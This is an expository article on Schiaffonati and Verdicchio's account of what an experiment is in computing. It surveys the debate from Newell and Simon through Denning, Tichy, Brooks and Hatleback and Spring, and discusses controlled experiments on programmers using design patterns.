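# Viola Schiaffonati and Mario Verdicchio on computing and the notion of experiment

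## The debate over whether computing is an experimental science

Computing is the study and design of computers, programs and the processes that run on them. Universities also call it computer science, informatics or computer engineering, and the choice of name often reflects an opinion about whether the field is a science, a branch of engineering or a part of mathematics. Viola Schiaffonati, a philosopher of science at the Politecnico di Milano, and Mario Verdicchio, then in the engineering department of the University of Bergamo, approached this old dispute through the field's experiments. *Computing and Experiments* (Schiaffonati and Verdicchio, 2013) asks what an experiment in computing is, how it compares with one in physics or biology, and what the comparison shows about what kind of discipline computing is. They prefer the word "computing" because it does not prejudge the answer.

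The dispute goes back to the field's mixed origins. *The Role and Relevance of Experimentation in Informatics*, a report by Andujar, Schiaffonati and colleagues on a 2012 workshop in Barcelona, includes a short history by Matti Tedre, a computing researcher then at Stockholm University. Tedre describes three traditions that came together in the 1930s and 1940s: mathematical logic, electrical engineering, and the mechanisation of calculation for science. People from each tradition kept their own idea of good work and have criticised one another ever since, the theorists for losing touch with real problems and the engineers for lack of rigour.

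### Observation and experiment

Someone who looks at a drop of water through a microscope is observing it. If that person first adds a chemical reagent that colours the microorganisms in the drop, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio count the procedure as an experiment, because the person has acted on the drop and is watching it under circumstances he or she created. The example shows intervention better than control, since a stain added out of habit doesn't test a hypothesis. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio give a stricter general definition, in which experimenters act and observe in a controlled context, with the aim of testing a particular hypothesis or finding support for it.

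In a controlled experiment, the relation under study does not depend on anything the experimenter has left out. The experimenter can hold a factor constant or make sure that its changes make no difference. For example, someone testing which of two programs sorts a list faster can keep the hardware and the data constant by running both on the same computer with the same list. Other jobs on the computer will still take up time at unpredictable moments, so the tester runs each program several hundred times in random order, which spreads the disturbances about equally between them. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio take their own example from physics. Galileo picked out two quantities, the distance a body falls and the time it takes, considered them as if there were no air, and found that the distance grows with the square of the time.

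In her part of the Barcelona report, Schiaffonati complains that people in computing confuse "experimental" with "empirical", which is a wider term. An empirical method needs only data that arise on their own, such as a web server's log, whereas an experimental method has to follow strict rules.

### Newell and Simon, and the "crisis" of 1979

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence at Carnegie-Mellon University, took the broadest view of what counts as an experiment. Their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, was printed in March 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. It called the field an empirical discipline and compared it with astronomy, economics and geology, whose ways of gathering evidence also fit badly with the textbook picture of an experiment. They wrote that "Each new machine that is built is an experiment",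 and said the same of each new program. In their view, the builder poses a question to nature by constructing the machine or program and gets the answer by watching it run.

They also thought that a few runs could be enough, because researchers can consult the design of an artefact, which a biologist studying a mouse cannot do. For example, the designer of a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, hopes that some trick will keep the search small, since the number of possible steps explodes as proofs get longer. To find out whether the trick worked, the designer doesn't have to build 100 copies and do statistics, but can run the program a few times, look inside it to see what went wrong, and move on to the next attempt.

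Newell and Simon expected all this building to produce general knowledge. Their chief example was the hypothesis that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores symbols and has processes for changing them, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They insisted that this hypothesis could be false and that only evidence about the world could decide it. They also distinguished the programs that people write for economic use from those that basic scientists write to discover something. But that distinction depends on the builder's purpose, and the lecture contains no rule for telling a good experiment from a poor one.

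In September 1979 Feldman and Sutherland published *Rejuvenating Experimental Computer Science*, a report to the National Science Foundation, the American agency that funds much basic research. They warned that much basic research in computing would stop without a large revival of experimental work at universities. The executive committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's professional society, backed them in a letter to the Foundation's director and to officials in the administration and Congress, and published the letter as a position on the "crisis in experimental computer science". It remained unclear what exactly was in crisis. Tedre finds that the Feldman report shifts between using "experimental" to mean new and untried and using it to mean based on experiments that test hypotheses.

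### Denning's case, from 1980 to 2013

Peter Denning, who wrote the letter with two others, tried to settle the definition of experimental computer science in October 1980, when he was president of ACM. Some colleagues held that the field was too young to have one. Denning rejected this excuse in *What is Experimental Computer Science?* He argued that computing was receiving money that could have gone to other sciences, and would lose it if its experiments didn't meet those sciences' standards. He required an apparatus to measure, a hypothesis to test, and a systematic analysis of the data to see whether they support the hypothesis.

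His examples are still among the plainest in the debate. One concerns hashing, which stores each record at a place in a table calculated from the record's name. By timing many look-ups, researchers can test whether the average search time stays the same however large the table is. To test whether interactive computing makes programmers more productive, they can set problems to people with terminals and people without. They can also test a model by comparing the response times it predicts with those of the real computer.

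Denning wanted to exclude tinkering, or "hacking" in the field's slang, from experimental computer science. Putting parts together to "see what happens" may teach the tinkerer something, he wrote, but it adds nothing to knowledge in the field. He asked for "a clear plan for testing a clear hypothesis". He also criticized referees who turned down proposals to repeat an experiment because somebody had already done it. In physics or medicine, he pointed out, a result has to survive such repetition.

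Two of the large projects Denning praised do not clearly meet this standard. One was Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT. According to Denning, its hypothesis was that a secure "computer utility" with shared files would make programmers significantly more productive and creative. He considered this confirmed because people had observed the finished system. He mentioned no comparison group or measure of creativity, although he had required much more for the test of interactive terminals.

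A year later, Denning had better examples. In *Performance Modeling*, Denning (1981) presented performance analysis, the study of how well computer systems work under load, as the part of computing that already met the standard of experimental science. In the mid-1960s, IBM researchers had built the M44/44X, a system that gave each user a simulated machine, and used it as laboratory apparatus. One open question was whether a computer could manage its own memory. When a program was too large for main memory, programmers planned by hand which pieces to load and when. David Sayre and his colleagues compared programs with the automatic memory manager on and off, changing only that factor. They concluded that a well-tuned automatic manager beats the best manual plan, but limited this claim to programs with "locality", meaning programs that keep returning to the same regions of memory for a while.

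Work on the same machine also revealed behavior nobody had designed. Les Belady and two colleagues studied a simple rule for making room in memory, which removes the page (a fixed-size block of data) that came in first. They showed that giving a program more memory could make matters worse, since one extra page could double the rate at which the system had to move pages in and out. This finding helps Denning's case a good deal, because people had to discover how the rule behaved even though they had written it.

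Denning's other model case was a decade of work on queueing networks, mathematical models in which jobs wait in line at a computer's processor, disks and other devices. One equation from this work gives the mean time *R* that a job spends on a visit to a device:

*R* = *S* × (1 + *Q* × (*N* − 1)/*N*)

*S* is the mean time the device needs to serve a job, *Q* is the mean number of jobs at the device, and *N* is the number of jobs in the whole system. With ten jobs in the system, a service time of 20 milliseconds and a mean queue of three, an arriving job finds 2.7 others there on average and spends 74 milliseconds at the device. Researchers who checked queueing network models against real computers typically found that the models estimated how busy a device was to within 5 per cent and its queue length to within 25 per cent. Denning admitted that more experiments were needed to find out which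 systems the equation approximates well. He added that development projects that are not experiments can matter just as much to the field.

*Computing as a Discipline* (Denning, Comer et al., 1989), the report of an ACM task force on the core of the field, divided the work of computing into theory, abstraction and design. Theory comes from mathematics, design from engineering, and abstraction from the experimental method. Abstraction, which the task force also considered calling "modeling" or "experimentation", has four steps: forming a hypothesis, building a model that yields a prediction, running an experiment to gather data, and analyzing the data. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio consider this list oversimplified. Design also has four steps, the last of which is testing the system. The task force therefore counted trying out a machine and observing the result as science in one case and engineering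 in the other. It considered it "irrational" to treat any of the three strands as the fundamental one, because in practice each appears within the others.

In his essays of the 2000s, Denning argued that computing is a science because of what it studies. The physicist Richard Feynman had told his students in 1983 that computer science is not a science because it does not study natural objects. Denning (2007) replied in *Computing Is a Natural Science* that scientists had since found information processes throughout nature, and cited the biologist David Baltimore, who described biology as an information science. Denning defined a computation as a sequence of representations in which a representation controls each transition. DNA computes under this definition, and computing is the study of both natural and artificial information processes.

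The reply rebuts Feynman only if the study of those natural processes belongs to computing, and a biologist might well say that it belongs to biology. It also doesn't answer the question from 1980, because the fact that cells process information doesn't make a programmer who tries out a new database an experimenter.

Denning and Rosenbloom (2009) raised the claim again in *Computing*. They placed computing alongside the physical, life and social sciences as a fourth "great domain of science" because all four share three features. Each domain has its own distinctive phenomena, its fields have structures and processes that constantly interact, and its influence reaches into every part of life. None of these features concerns experiments. Earlier in the essay, however, Denning and Rosenbloom describe science as a search for recurrent phenomena in which people build models and use experiments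 to validate or refute them, and they say that "much of computing conforms to these ideals". They thought computing could be a science while also containing large parts of engineering and mathematics.

In 2013 Denning wrote that "Computing is now accepted as science", though he was more careful about the fourth domain, which he described as something that "some of us even believe". Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, quotes the first line as an example of a view that people adopt without much discussion. Snodgrass and Denning (2014), in *The Science of Computer Science*, closed an online symposium on the question, which had more than a dozen contributors. The introduction to their statement treats the field's mathematical and engineering sides as familiar, and its claim to be a true science as "perhaps more controversial". Over these three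 decades Denning mostly added to his position, keeping the demand for models and tests and making a further claim about the subject matter.

### Tichy and Brooks

Walter Tichy made the most urgent plea for experiments in his 1998 article *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?* He wrote that only experiments test theories, and that without them computer science was "in danger of drying up and becoming an auxiliary discipline". He took the pressure on researchers to concentrate on applications as a sign that this was already happening. Tichy had no doubt that computing was a fundamental science, and he inferred that it should be practised as one.

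Frederick Brooks, of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, rejected the premise that computing is a science. He disputed the discipline's name in his acceptance lecture as the first winner of an ACM award named after Allen Newell. The printed lecture, *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks 1996), takes a science to be concerned with "the discovery of facts and laws". Brooks remembered his department following Newell and Simon when it called itself "computer science", a choice he had come to think was a mistake. He quoted an old academic joke that anything which has to call itself a science isn't one. He gave his argument more clearly in the summary of a later lecture, *The Computer Scientist As Toolsmith* (Brooks 2004), where he says "we do not study nature; we make things", mostly as tools for other people. As Schiaffonati and Verdicchio read him, the wrong name also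 leads researchers to accept a ranking in which natural scientists stand above engineers.

Brooks wanted his colleagues to resist the habits of mind that come from thinking of themselves as scientists, though he did not propose a new name for the field. The first defences he listed were a constant focus on users and continual evaluation, so a toolsmith also has to test tools. Someone can therefore agree with Tichy that computing needs far more careful testing and with Brooks that it is not a science.

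### What people in computing call an experiment

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "experimental". In *Experimental Computer Science*, Feitelson (2006) distinguishes three meanings of the title. In reports about research funding, such as the 1979 report, "experimental" is the opposite of "theoretical" and covers university work in which people build real systems, largely to show that it can be done. A group that writes a new operating system is doing experimental computer science in this sense even before it measures anything. Denning uses the term for the mathematical modelling of computer systems, together with experiments whose results designers use to correct their work. For example, early systems for moving pages in and out of memory disappointed their designers until modelling and measurement led to better rules. The third meaning, which Feitelson associates with Tichy, is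 the evaluation of computer systems by the ordinary methods of the natural sciences, as when a second group repeats a published speed test to see whether the result holds.

Feitelson accepts all of this and also asks for more observation. Until the early 1990s, the usual model of traffic on computer networks was a Poisson process, in which messages arrive independently of one another, so busy and quiet moments even out over longer periods. Then researchers recorded real traffic and found that the bursts do not even out and that the pattern looks similar at short and long time scales. This important discovery was an observation by the water-drop criterion, because nobody had to intervene in the network to make it.

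He is more critical of the "experimental results" that fill many papers. Researchers usually compare a system they have invested heavily in with restricted or less optimised versions of its competitors, and almost nobody repeats the comparison independently.

Tedre gives a finer list of five common uses of "experiment" in the Barcelona report, and again in 2015, distinguishing them by what the researchers do not yet know. The examples here are simple illustrations, and the last is adapted from Denning.

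| Use of the word | What is still unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility demonstration | Whether a task can be automated at all | A team shows a first program that turns speech into text on a telephone |
| Trial | How well a new system meets its specification | Engineers check whether a database answers the 1,000 queries a second that the contract requires |
| Field test | How well the system works where people will use it | A hospital plans its night shifts with a new program for a month |
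| Comparison | Whether one solution does better than its rivals on the same data | Two route planners solve the same 500 delivery problems |
| Controlled experiment | Whether two factors are connected, or one causes the other | Programmers with and without interactive terminals work on the same problems |

The rows overlap. Denning called his test of several paging rules under the same workload a controlled experiment, but on this list it would be a comparison. The two differ in how widely their results apply. The comparison of route planners shows which one performs best on those 500 problems, while Tedre recommends the controlled experiment to anyone who wants a result that generalises.

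Tedre describes how authors in computing use the word "experiment" and leaves open how they should use it. He concedes that many people would object to calling a feasibility demonstration an experiment, because the term has a special meaning in science, and he thinks they are right. Schiaffonati builds on his list of kinds of experiment to propose another, the explorative experiment. But because the list only records usage, it does not settle the disagreement between Newell and Simon, who would have kept feasibility demonstrations, its first row, and Denning, who in 1980 would have excluded any demonstration without a hypothesis behind it.

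## The argument of "Computing and Experiments" and the reply to it

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio compare experiments rather than check whether computing fits a definition of science, because they find much more agreement about what an experiment is. Philosophers still disagree about what counts as science, and the obvious tests give bad results. If aiming to describe, predict and explain things were enough, astrology would qualify. Successful prediction doesn't settle the matter either, because for many years Earth-centred astronomy made better predictions than Copernicus's system.

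This avoids the quarrel over definitions, but it also limits what they can conclude. How well computing matches the notion of experiment would not settle whether computing is a science, since astronomy is a science even though astronomers can rarely experiment on stars. They also admit that "experiment" has no precise definition, and they work from a list of features that took shape in seventeenth-century physics.

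### Why proof is not enough

If computing were just a branch of mathematics, it would need no experiments. In 1962 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that instead of debugging programs, programmers should prove that the programs meet their specifications and have another program check the proof. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio answer, following Tedre, that such a proof can show that a program meets its specification but cannot show that it behaves as people intended.

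Suppose the specification for a lift says that the doors may open only when a sensor reports that the lift is level with a floor. A programmer can prove that the control program obeys this rule. But if dust makes the sensor stick, the doors will open onto an empty shaft even though the proof is correct. The mistake is the assumption that the sensor works, and only evidence about real sensors can reveal it. That evidence need not come from an experiment, since a repairman's records might show the fault just as well. The argument therefore establishes that computing is empirical, but not that it needs controlled experiments.

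### Four principles and the cold fusion affair

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio measure experiments against four principles: comparison, reproducibility and repeatability (which they treat as a pair), justification, and explanation.

Comparison requires experimenters to know what others have done and to document their own work so that later researchers can compare new results with it. It also requires them to report anomalies. The paper's example is the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the difference. Astronomers then found it almost exactly there. The case shows why anomalies matter, but it is an odd choice for a paper about experiments, because nobody intervened in what was being studied.

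A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it independently from the same starting conditions, with the same type of instruments and the same techniques. It is repeatable if it occurs in several trials at different times and places, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio add that scientists seldom repeat an experiment exactly. They usually try to do it better, with less noise, and repeat it exactly only when they don't believe the result.

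Justification and explanation require experimenters to interpret their data and support their conclusions with all of it, which includes giving reasons to trust the instruments. A biologist who injects a fluid into a cell and sees the predicted change of colour through a microscope has some reason to trust the microscope. Seeing the same change through a different kind of microscope is another reason. Even so, some results that passed such checks have turned out to be wrong.

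In 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced to the press that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They said that only a nuclear process could explain how much heat their apparatus gave off. *Nature* rejected their paper, but the *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry* accepted it. The paper had five references, three of them to their own work, although nuclear physicists had written a great deal on the subject. Pons and Fleischmann gave too few details for others to reproduce the experiment and no adequate evidence of systematic trials. They had worked in secret for five years, so no outside critic could have caught their mistakes. The results later proved impossible to repeat.

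Schiaffonati and Verdicchio tell this story to illustrate reproducibility and repeatability, but it also illustrates the other principles. The short list of references is a failure of comparison. The worst failure of justification was that the two chemists took the absence of neutrons as proof of a new type of nuclear reaction, when it could also have meant that no fusion was taking place. The affair is a rather easy test of the principles, because Pons and Fleischmann broke all of them. Papers in computing more often fail in smaller ways, for example when careful authors forget to report a setting.

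### The case against earlier writers

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio say that earlier calls for experiments in computing use unclear concepts, give too few concrete examples, and neglect engineering. The last two complaints are easy to support. The computer scientist Amnon Eden wrote in 2007 that the field must combine deduction with scientific experimentation, and Schiaffonati and Verdicchio reasonably ask what that means in practice. Tichy urged his colleagues to experiment as physicists and biologists do, without asking whether people who build things need different experiments.

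Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's complaints about concepts are often too harsh. They accuse Denning's task force of reducing the experimental method to a list of four steps. The list is thin, with no step for controlling other factors or for having a second team repeat the work. But it takes up only a few lines in a report on what students should learn, and the task force added that scientists expect to repeat the steps when predictions and evidence disagree. The task force did not neglect engineering either, since design was one of its three equal strands.

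They also say that Denning's 1980 letter reduces experimental science to classifying knowledge that comes from observation. Denning did write a sentence to that effect, but in the same letter he demanded that results survive repetition, which comes close to their own principle of reproducibility. They further object that Denning, in a 2005 column, traced the scientific method back to Francis Bacon without mentioning Galileo. This objection is hard to take seriously, because Denning's argument doesn't depend on who came first, and Schiaffonati and Verdicchio themselves credit Bacon with starting the tradition that treats an experiment as a question.

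They accuse Newell and Simon of blurring "empirical" and "experimental". Their evidence is that the lecture first treats the two words as different and later describes computer science as an empirical inquiry like any other science. But one can think that every science is empirical without thinking that every science does experiments. Newell and Simon plainly use "empirical" as the wider word when they describe the psychology of problem solving. They list two kinds of empirical activity there: observing and experimenting on people who are solving problems, and writing programs that model what those people do.

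Newell and Simon do blur the notion of experiment when they count every new machine as one, however little its builders control or repeat. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio also make this complaint, and it is much stronger than their other one.

### Experimenting on one's own creations

Their own proposal starts from the technical artefact, an object that people make to serve a function, together with a plan for using it. The makers of a route planner, for example, want it to find short routes, and they expect the driver to enter a destination and follow the directions. People who test it want to know whether it works, or works better than a rival. A physicist does not ask this about a falling stone, because the stone has no function. But large artefacts often surprise their designers, especially when they interact with other people and the physical surroundings. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio therefore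 think that experimenters in computing both check whether an artefact serves its purpose, as engineers do, and investigate how a complex system behaves, as natural scientists do.

Natural scientists are traditionally expected to stand outside the phenomenon they explain. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio, again following Tedre, doubt that people in computing can do so when they have created the phenomenon themselves. The worry that the builder already knows the answer is often unfounded, as Belady's work on memory showed. A more serious worry is that the builder wants a particular answer, since someone who has spent two years on a program would like it to do well. But a chemist who has made a new drug would also like it to work, and in both fields it helps to let people without a stake run the test. The builder's position is therefore a strong argument for independent testing, but a weaker one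 for a new idea of what an experiment is.

They also repeat Tedre's remark that experiments on artefacts reveal more about the people who built them than about the world. That is true when a test uncovers a programmer's mistake, but less so when the result holds for every machine that follows a certain rule, whoever built it.

Their best example of an old principle in a new setting comes from signal processing, the branch of computing that deals with images, sound and similar data. In *Reproducible Research in Signal Processing*, Vandewalle, Kovačević and Vetterli (2009) divided reproducibility into three parts: the algorithm (the method of calculation), the code that carries it out, and the data. They asked two or three reviewers to judge each of the 134 papers that *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* published in 2004. Authors described the algorithm in enough detail in 84 per cent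 of cases, gave exact parameter values in 71 per cent, and put their data online in 33 per cent and their code in only 9 per cent. The true figures may have been worse, because the reviewers recorded impressions and did not try to rebuild anything, and researchers often notice a missing detail only when they try to write the program themselves.

The same survey found a problem that a physicist would hardly expect. Many researchers tested their methods on a standard photograph known as Lena, but copies in different sizes, in colour and in grey, were circulating on the web, and a result about image compression depends on which copy the researchers used. Vandewalle and colleagues also admitted that they could not reproduce one of their own papers, because they had several versions of the code and no longer knew which one had made the published pictures.

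Dividing reproducibility this way makes clear what researchers should share. It also brings out a difference from physics, since a second team in computing can often run the same program on the same data. Doing so mainly checks that the first team reported its work correctly. A team that writes its own program from the description learns more, because it finds out whether the result depended on some accident of the original code.

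Schiaffonati and Verdicchio conclude that experimenters in computing cannot simply adopt the classical procedure and will have to develop their own, "starting from science but moving beyond it". They still look to the traditional principles for inspiration. They think that rigour helps a discipline progress whether or not it counts as a science, and that researchers should prefer it to "do-it-yourself approaches". They point to a few fields where people have begun to work out new procedures, but do not otherwise say what these would look like.

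### Hatleback and Spring on mechanisms

Eric Hatleback and Jonathan Spring replied in the same journal in 2014. They objected mainly to the claim that calling for experiments in computing does not mean making its methods more like those of traditional sciences. They thought computing would benefit from becoming more like those sciences, and they recommended using the idea of a mechanism, which philosophers had developed largely by studying biology. A mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting state to a final one. In a doorbell, the entities are a button, a wire and a bell, and the activities are pressing, conducting and ringing. On this view, an experiment succeeds when it helps to explain how a mechanism works.

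Hatleback and Spring divide the mechanisms in computing into physical and engineered ones. A mechanism is engineered if a rational agent can change its entities or activities during the investigation, and physical if nobody can. It doesn't matter who made the equipment. Whether people differ in their typing rhythm is a question about a physical mechanism, even though a factory made the keyboard, because no one can redesign human typists during the study. A script that makes a server store false internet addresses is engineered, because the attacker can rewrite it at any time.

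Their main illustration is an imaginary device called Warhol's Calculator. It has five buttons: 1, 2, +, − and ENTER. Each button sends the contents of a stored file to the part that calculates. Every second the device swaps the files behind "1" and "2", and every two seconds it swaps those behind "+" and "−". A user who doesn't know about the swaps repeatedly enters 1 + 1. Hatleback and Spring give the first three answers, and the later ones can be worked out from the timing of the swaps.

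| Seconds since the first try | What "1" sends | What "+" does | Answer to 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | adds | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | adds | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | subtracts | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | subtracts | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | adds | 2 |

Someone who tried the sum only once every four seconds would get 2 every time and would report an ordinary calculator. But the device follows a fixed timetable, so a patient experimenter could work out its cycle. The real difficulty begins with a variant that Hatleback and Spring add, in which Warhol himself sits behind the experimenter and flips a switch whenever he likes, because he can react during the test. Researchers in computer security do have such opponents. A sorting program is as engineered as the calculator, but someone timing it usually has no such opponent and can ask colleagues not to edit it until the test is over.

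To find out what a good experiment requires, Hatleback and Spring looked at an arbitrarily chosen article in *The Journal of Experimental Biology* on how seabirds called Cory's shearwaters find their colony across open sea. In each of two runs, the experimenters interfered with the magnetic sense of eight birds and the sense of smell of another eight, and left eight untreated. The results strongly suggested that the birds need their sense of smell.

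Hatleback and Spring draw four requirements from this study. Internal validity means that the set-up can support the reported result without systematic error, which the three groups of birds helped to ensure. External validity means that the mechanism works in the experiment as it does in the wild, so the biologists chose only birds that had returned to the colony in the last two nights and were eager to get back to their nests. Containment means that no outside cause disturbs the result and that the experiment does no harm afterwards, so the biologists put plaster eggs in the nests, incubated the real ones, and used a nasal wash that wore off within a few weeks. Transparency means describing the mechanism without gaps, which other researchers need to repeat the work.

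Research on malicious software, or malware, often falls short of these requirements. Hatleback and Spring cite a review of 36 papers by Christian Rossow and colleagues, who found clearly significant problems with basic correctness in at least nine of them. In 71 per cent of cases the authors did not describe containment, so a reader could not tell what had stopped the malware from spreading to other people's computers. Some of these teams may have taken precautions without mentioning them.

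Hatleback and Spring had also tried to replicate an experiment themselves. They picked what looked like the most replicable one from a leading security conference of 2013, on a method for hiding information in flash memory. They obtained the very device that the original team had used and wrote to the team for help, but they still could not run it.

Finally, Hatleback and Spring proposed an addition to a list of the roles of experiment by Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics. Franklin's list includes showing that an entity, such as a particle, exists, and they added showing that an activity occurs. For example, a security researcher who already knows that the malware and the infected computers exist might run the malware in a laboratory to learn how the computers receive commands. As Hatleback and Spring acknowledge, biologists do the same when they study how a cell makes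 proteins. The new role therefore makes computing look more like biology, which suits their argument.

### How much the two sides disagree

Hatleback and Spring attack a stronger claim than Schiaffonati and Verdicchio make. They object that an engineering discipline that avoided the experimental methods of science would seem unable to learn from science at all. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio say that nobody can transfer those methods without adapting them, and they never recommend avoiding them. Hatleback and Spring themselves adapt the methods when they suggest adding security concerns to the requirement of containment.

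In practice the two lists of rules overlap a good deal. Transparency serves much the same purpose as reproducibility, and both sides want experimenters to rule out other explanations. Hatleback and Spring add safety and the question of whether a laboratory result holds outside the laboratory, which are not among Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's four principles. Both are useful to anyone who experiments on artefacts that strangers will use.

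Hatleback and Spring's evidence does not quite fit their theory, though. They say that the methods of established sciences help most clearly with physical mechanisms, but malware is engineered, and they concede in a note that the malware review suggests a benefit for engineered mechanisms too. Rossow and his colleagues had also drawn up their own standards of correctness, transparency, realism and safety, which Hatleback and Spring show correspond to the four requirements from biology. This supports the requirements, but it also suggests that researchers can reach them by thinking hard about malware.

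Hatleback and Spring also insist that a good experiment in computing targets either a physical or an engineered mechanism, but not both, because varying both would leave the cause of the result in doubt. This is the weakest part of the reply, since experimenters in many sciences vary two factors at once without confusing them. Suppose a server starts losing records after an update in a hot summer. The new code may be faulty, or the heat may be disturbing the memory chips. An engineer can run both the old and the new code on a cool machine and on a hot one. If records disappear only when the new code runs on the hot machine, the two causes work together, and tests that varied only one kind of mechanism could easily have missed this.

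The definitions are also inconsistent here. Under one, a mechanism is engineered if an agent can change its entities or its activities, while under another, both have to be engineered. Neither neatly fits a machine that can fail because of either its code or its chips.

### Later responses

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's paper did not start a large debate. One count in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, lists ten citations of it. The mechanistic reply had its clearest influence in computer security, mostly through Spring's own work. In 2017 he and Hatleback applied the approach to break-ins on computer networks. *Security intrusions as mechanisms* (2017), a post about that work on the blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that good investigators already look for mechanisms, but that nobody has described their methods well enough to teach them to beginners. A later set of slides, *Avoiding Pseudoscience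 in the Science of Security*, reuses the requirements from 2014 but changes "the mechanism under experimentation" to the mechanism "under observation".

In 2014 Spring and Hatleback had assumed that a science must have experiments. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reject this assumption in *Practicing a Science of Security*, since meteorologists cannot set off hurricanes and researchers who study extinction cannot arrange meteor impacts. They ask for "structured observation", which includes case studies as well as experiments. They also suspect that looking to biology or physics for advice may be a mistake, and recommend the philosophy of science instead, which is close to what Schiaffonati and Verdicchio had advised. They keep the 2014 reply's demand for transparency, but they hold that security research is already a science, and they name Hatleback as someone who thinks it is not one yet.

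## Software engineering and experiments on programmers

Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's next joint paper, *Rethinking Experiments in a Socio-Technical Perspective* (2015), is largely about external validity, one of the four requirements that Hatleback and Spring took from biology. The paper deals with software engineering, the part of computing concerned with how people plan, write, test and maintain programs. Software engineering researchers often want to know whether a method or tool helps programmers, and some run controlled experiments on people to find out, much as psychologists do.

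Schiaffonati and Verdicchio selected from the 50 most cited papers that the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* published between 2003 and 2012. They treated 11 as controlled experiments and analysed the seven that involved people. Only four of the seven were presented as controlled experiments, but Schiaffonati and Verdicchio thought the procedures in the other three were equally rigorous. They admit that the sample is limited and that many experiments in the field appear in conference proceedings instead. Ranking papers by citations also favours older work and popular topics, so seven papers chosen this way can show that a difficulty arises but not how often.

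### Testing design patterns on professionals

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem in program design. In the Observer pattern, for example, a program that receives stock prices can keep a list of windows and notify each one when a price changes, so a programmer who wants a new kind of window only has to add it to the list. Patterns make programs more flexible but usually longer, and when the problem is simple they may only confuse the next programmer.

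Prechelt, Unger and colleagues tested this in 1997 on 29 unpaid volunteers, all professionals from one company, who answered with pen and paper (*A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions*). Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 44 paid subjects and real programming tools (*A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, 2004). Thirty-nine of the subjects were professionals from 11 companies, and five were master's or doctoral students. Walter Tichy, who called in 1998 for more experiments, worked on both studies and taught the same course on patterns in each.

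The researchers used four short programs, each in two versions that did the same job, one with the pattern under test and one with a simpler design. Every subject worked on all four programs, two with the pattern and two without. They worked on two before the course and two after it. The tasks were to add features and answer questions about how the code behaved. The researchers timed each task and graded the solutions from 1 to 5. Their software also saved a copy of the code whenever a subject tried to compile it, so they could see where people got stuck.

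After the course, subjects working with Observer needed 48 per cent less time for the first task than those with the simpler version, and 72 per cent less for the second. Subjects did badly with Visitor, a more complicated pattern that separates the operations on a data structure from the structure itself. Before the course, only three of the 12 subjects who had Visitor in their program used it in the main programming task. After the course, four out of ten did, and only one of them succeeded. The original experiment had found Observer harmful and Visitor roughly neutral. Vokáč and colleagues concluded that patterns are not good or bad in general.

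Schiaffonati and Verdicchio nevertheless write that the experiment proved the benefits of design patterns for maintenance, and an argument about the real world depends on this claim. Most of the subjects knew little about patterns, and Vokáč and colleagues expected more experienced programmers to benefit even more. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio therefore accept that the difference in experience doesn't threaten the result. But with the Abstract Factory pattern, subjects took 62 per cent longer after the course than others had taken before it. Vokáč and colleagues suspected that the course was too short and that people tried to use a pattern they only half understood. If so, the benefit doesn't grow steadily with knowledge.

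The experiment was still unrealistic in other ways, despite the better tools. The programs had between 342 and 683 lines, and real ones are much larger. Vokáč and colleagues reply that programmers in industry also make small changes, and that large changes often consist of many small ones. This is a fair answer about the tasks, but it doesn't address how several patterns interact in a large program, which they agree their experiment could not have revealed. Several subjects also gave up without fixing solutions that didn't work, which a company with a waiting customer cannot do. The researchers dropped all data from four people who didn't know the programming language well enough. This made the comparison cleaner but the subjects less representative of industry, where some programmers are weak too.

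FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three more attempts to repeat the original study, two with mixed results and one that failed. Wilson (2016), in *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables*, reviews a larger effort by Jonathan Krein and colleagues, who ran the experiment at four universities in three countries. The effect differed from site to site, but differences in participants' experience and knowledge of patterns explained enough of the variation to allow general conclusions, based on 126 participants from the new and earlier studies. One pattern, Decorator, helped maintainers who already knew something about it, so the differences between people that had been a nuisance in earlier studies became part of the finding.

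### Personal judgement and faulty design

The most cited of the seven studies is about class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a program as boxes and the relations between them as lines. In *Building measure-based prediction models for UML class diagram maintainability*, Genero, Manso, Visaggio and colleagues (2007) asked whether simple counts, such as the number of lines between boxes, predict how easily people can understand and change a diagram. Their subjects were 38 third-year students in Spain and 23 final-year students in Italy. The results supported the idea, and the counts also seemed to agree with the students' own ratings of how complex the diagrams were.

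Schiaffonati and Verdicchio name each study after its first author. The remaining five are those of De Lucia, Fenton, Karlsson, Reinhartz-Berger and Shull.

| Study | Subjects | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| De Lucia | 20 first-year and 12 second-year master's students | Whether a tool saves time in finding which parts of a project belong together, such as a requirement and the code that fulfils it |
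| Fenton | Managers of 31 software projects in consumer electronics | How well a statistical model predicts the number of defects in a program |
| Karlsson | 16 people, including PhD students and a professor, and later 30 master's students | Which way of ranking requirements is quickest, easiest and most accurate |
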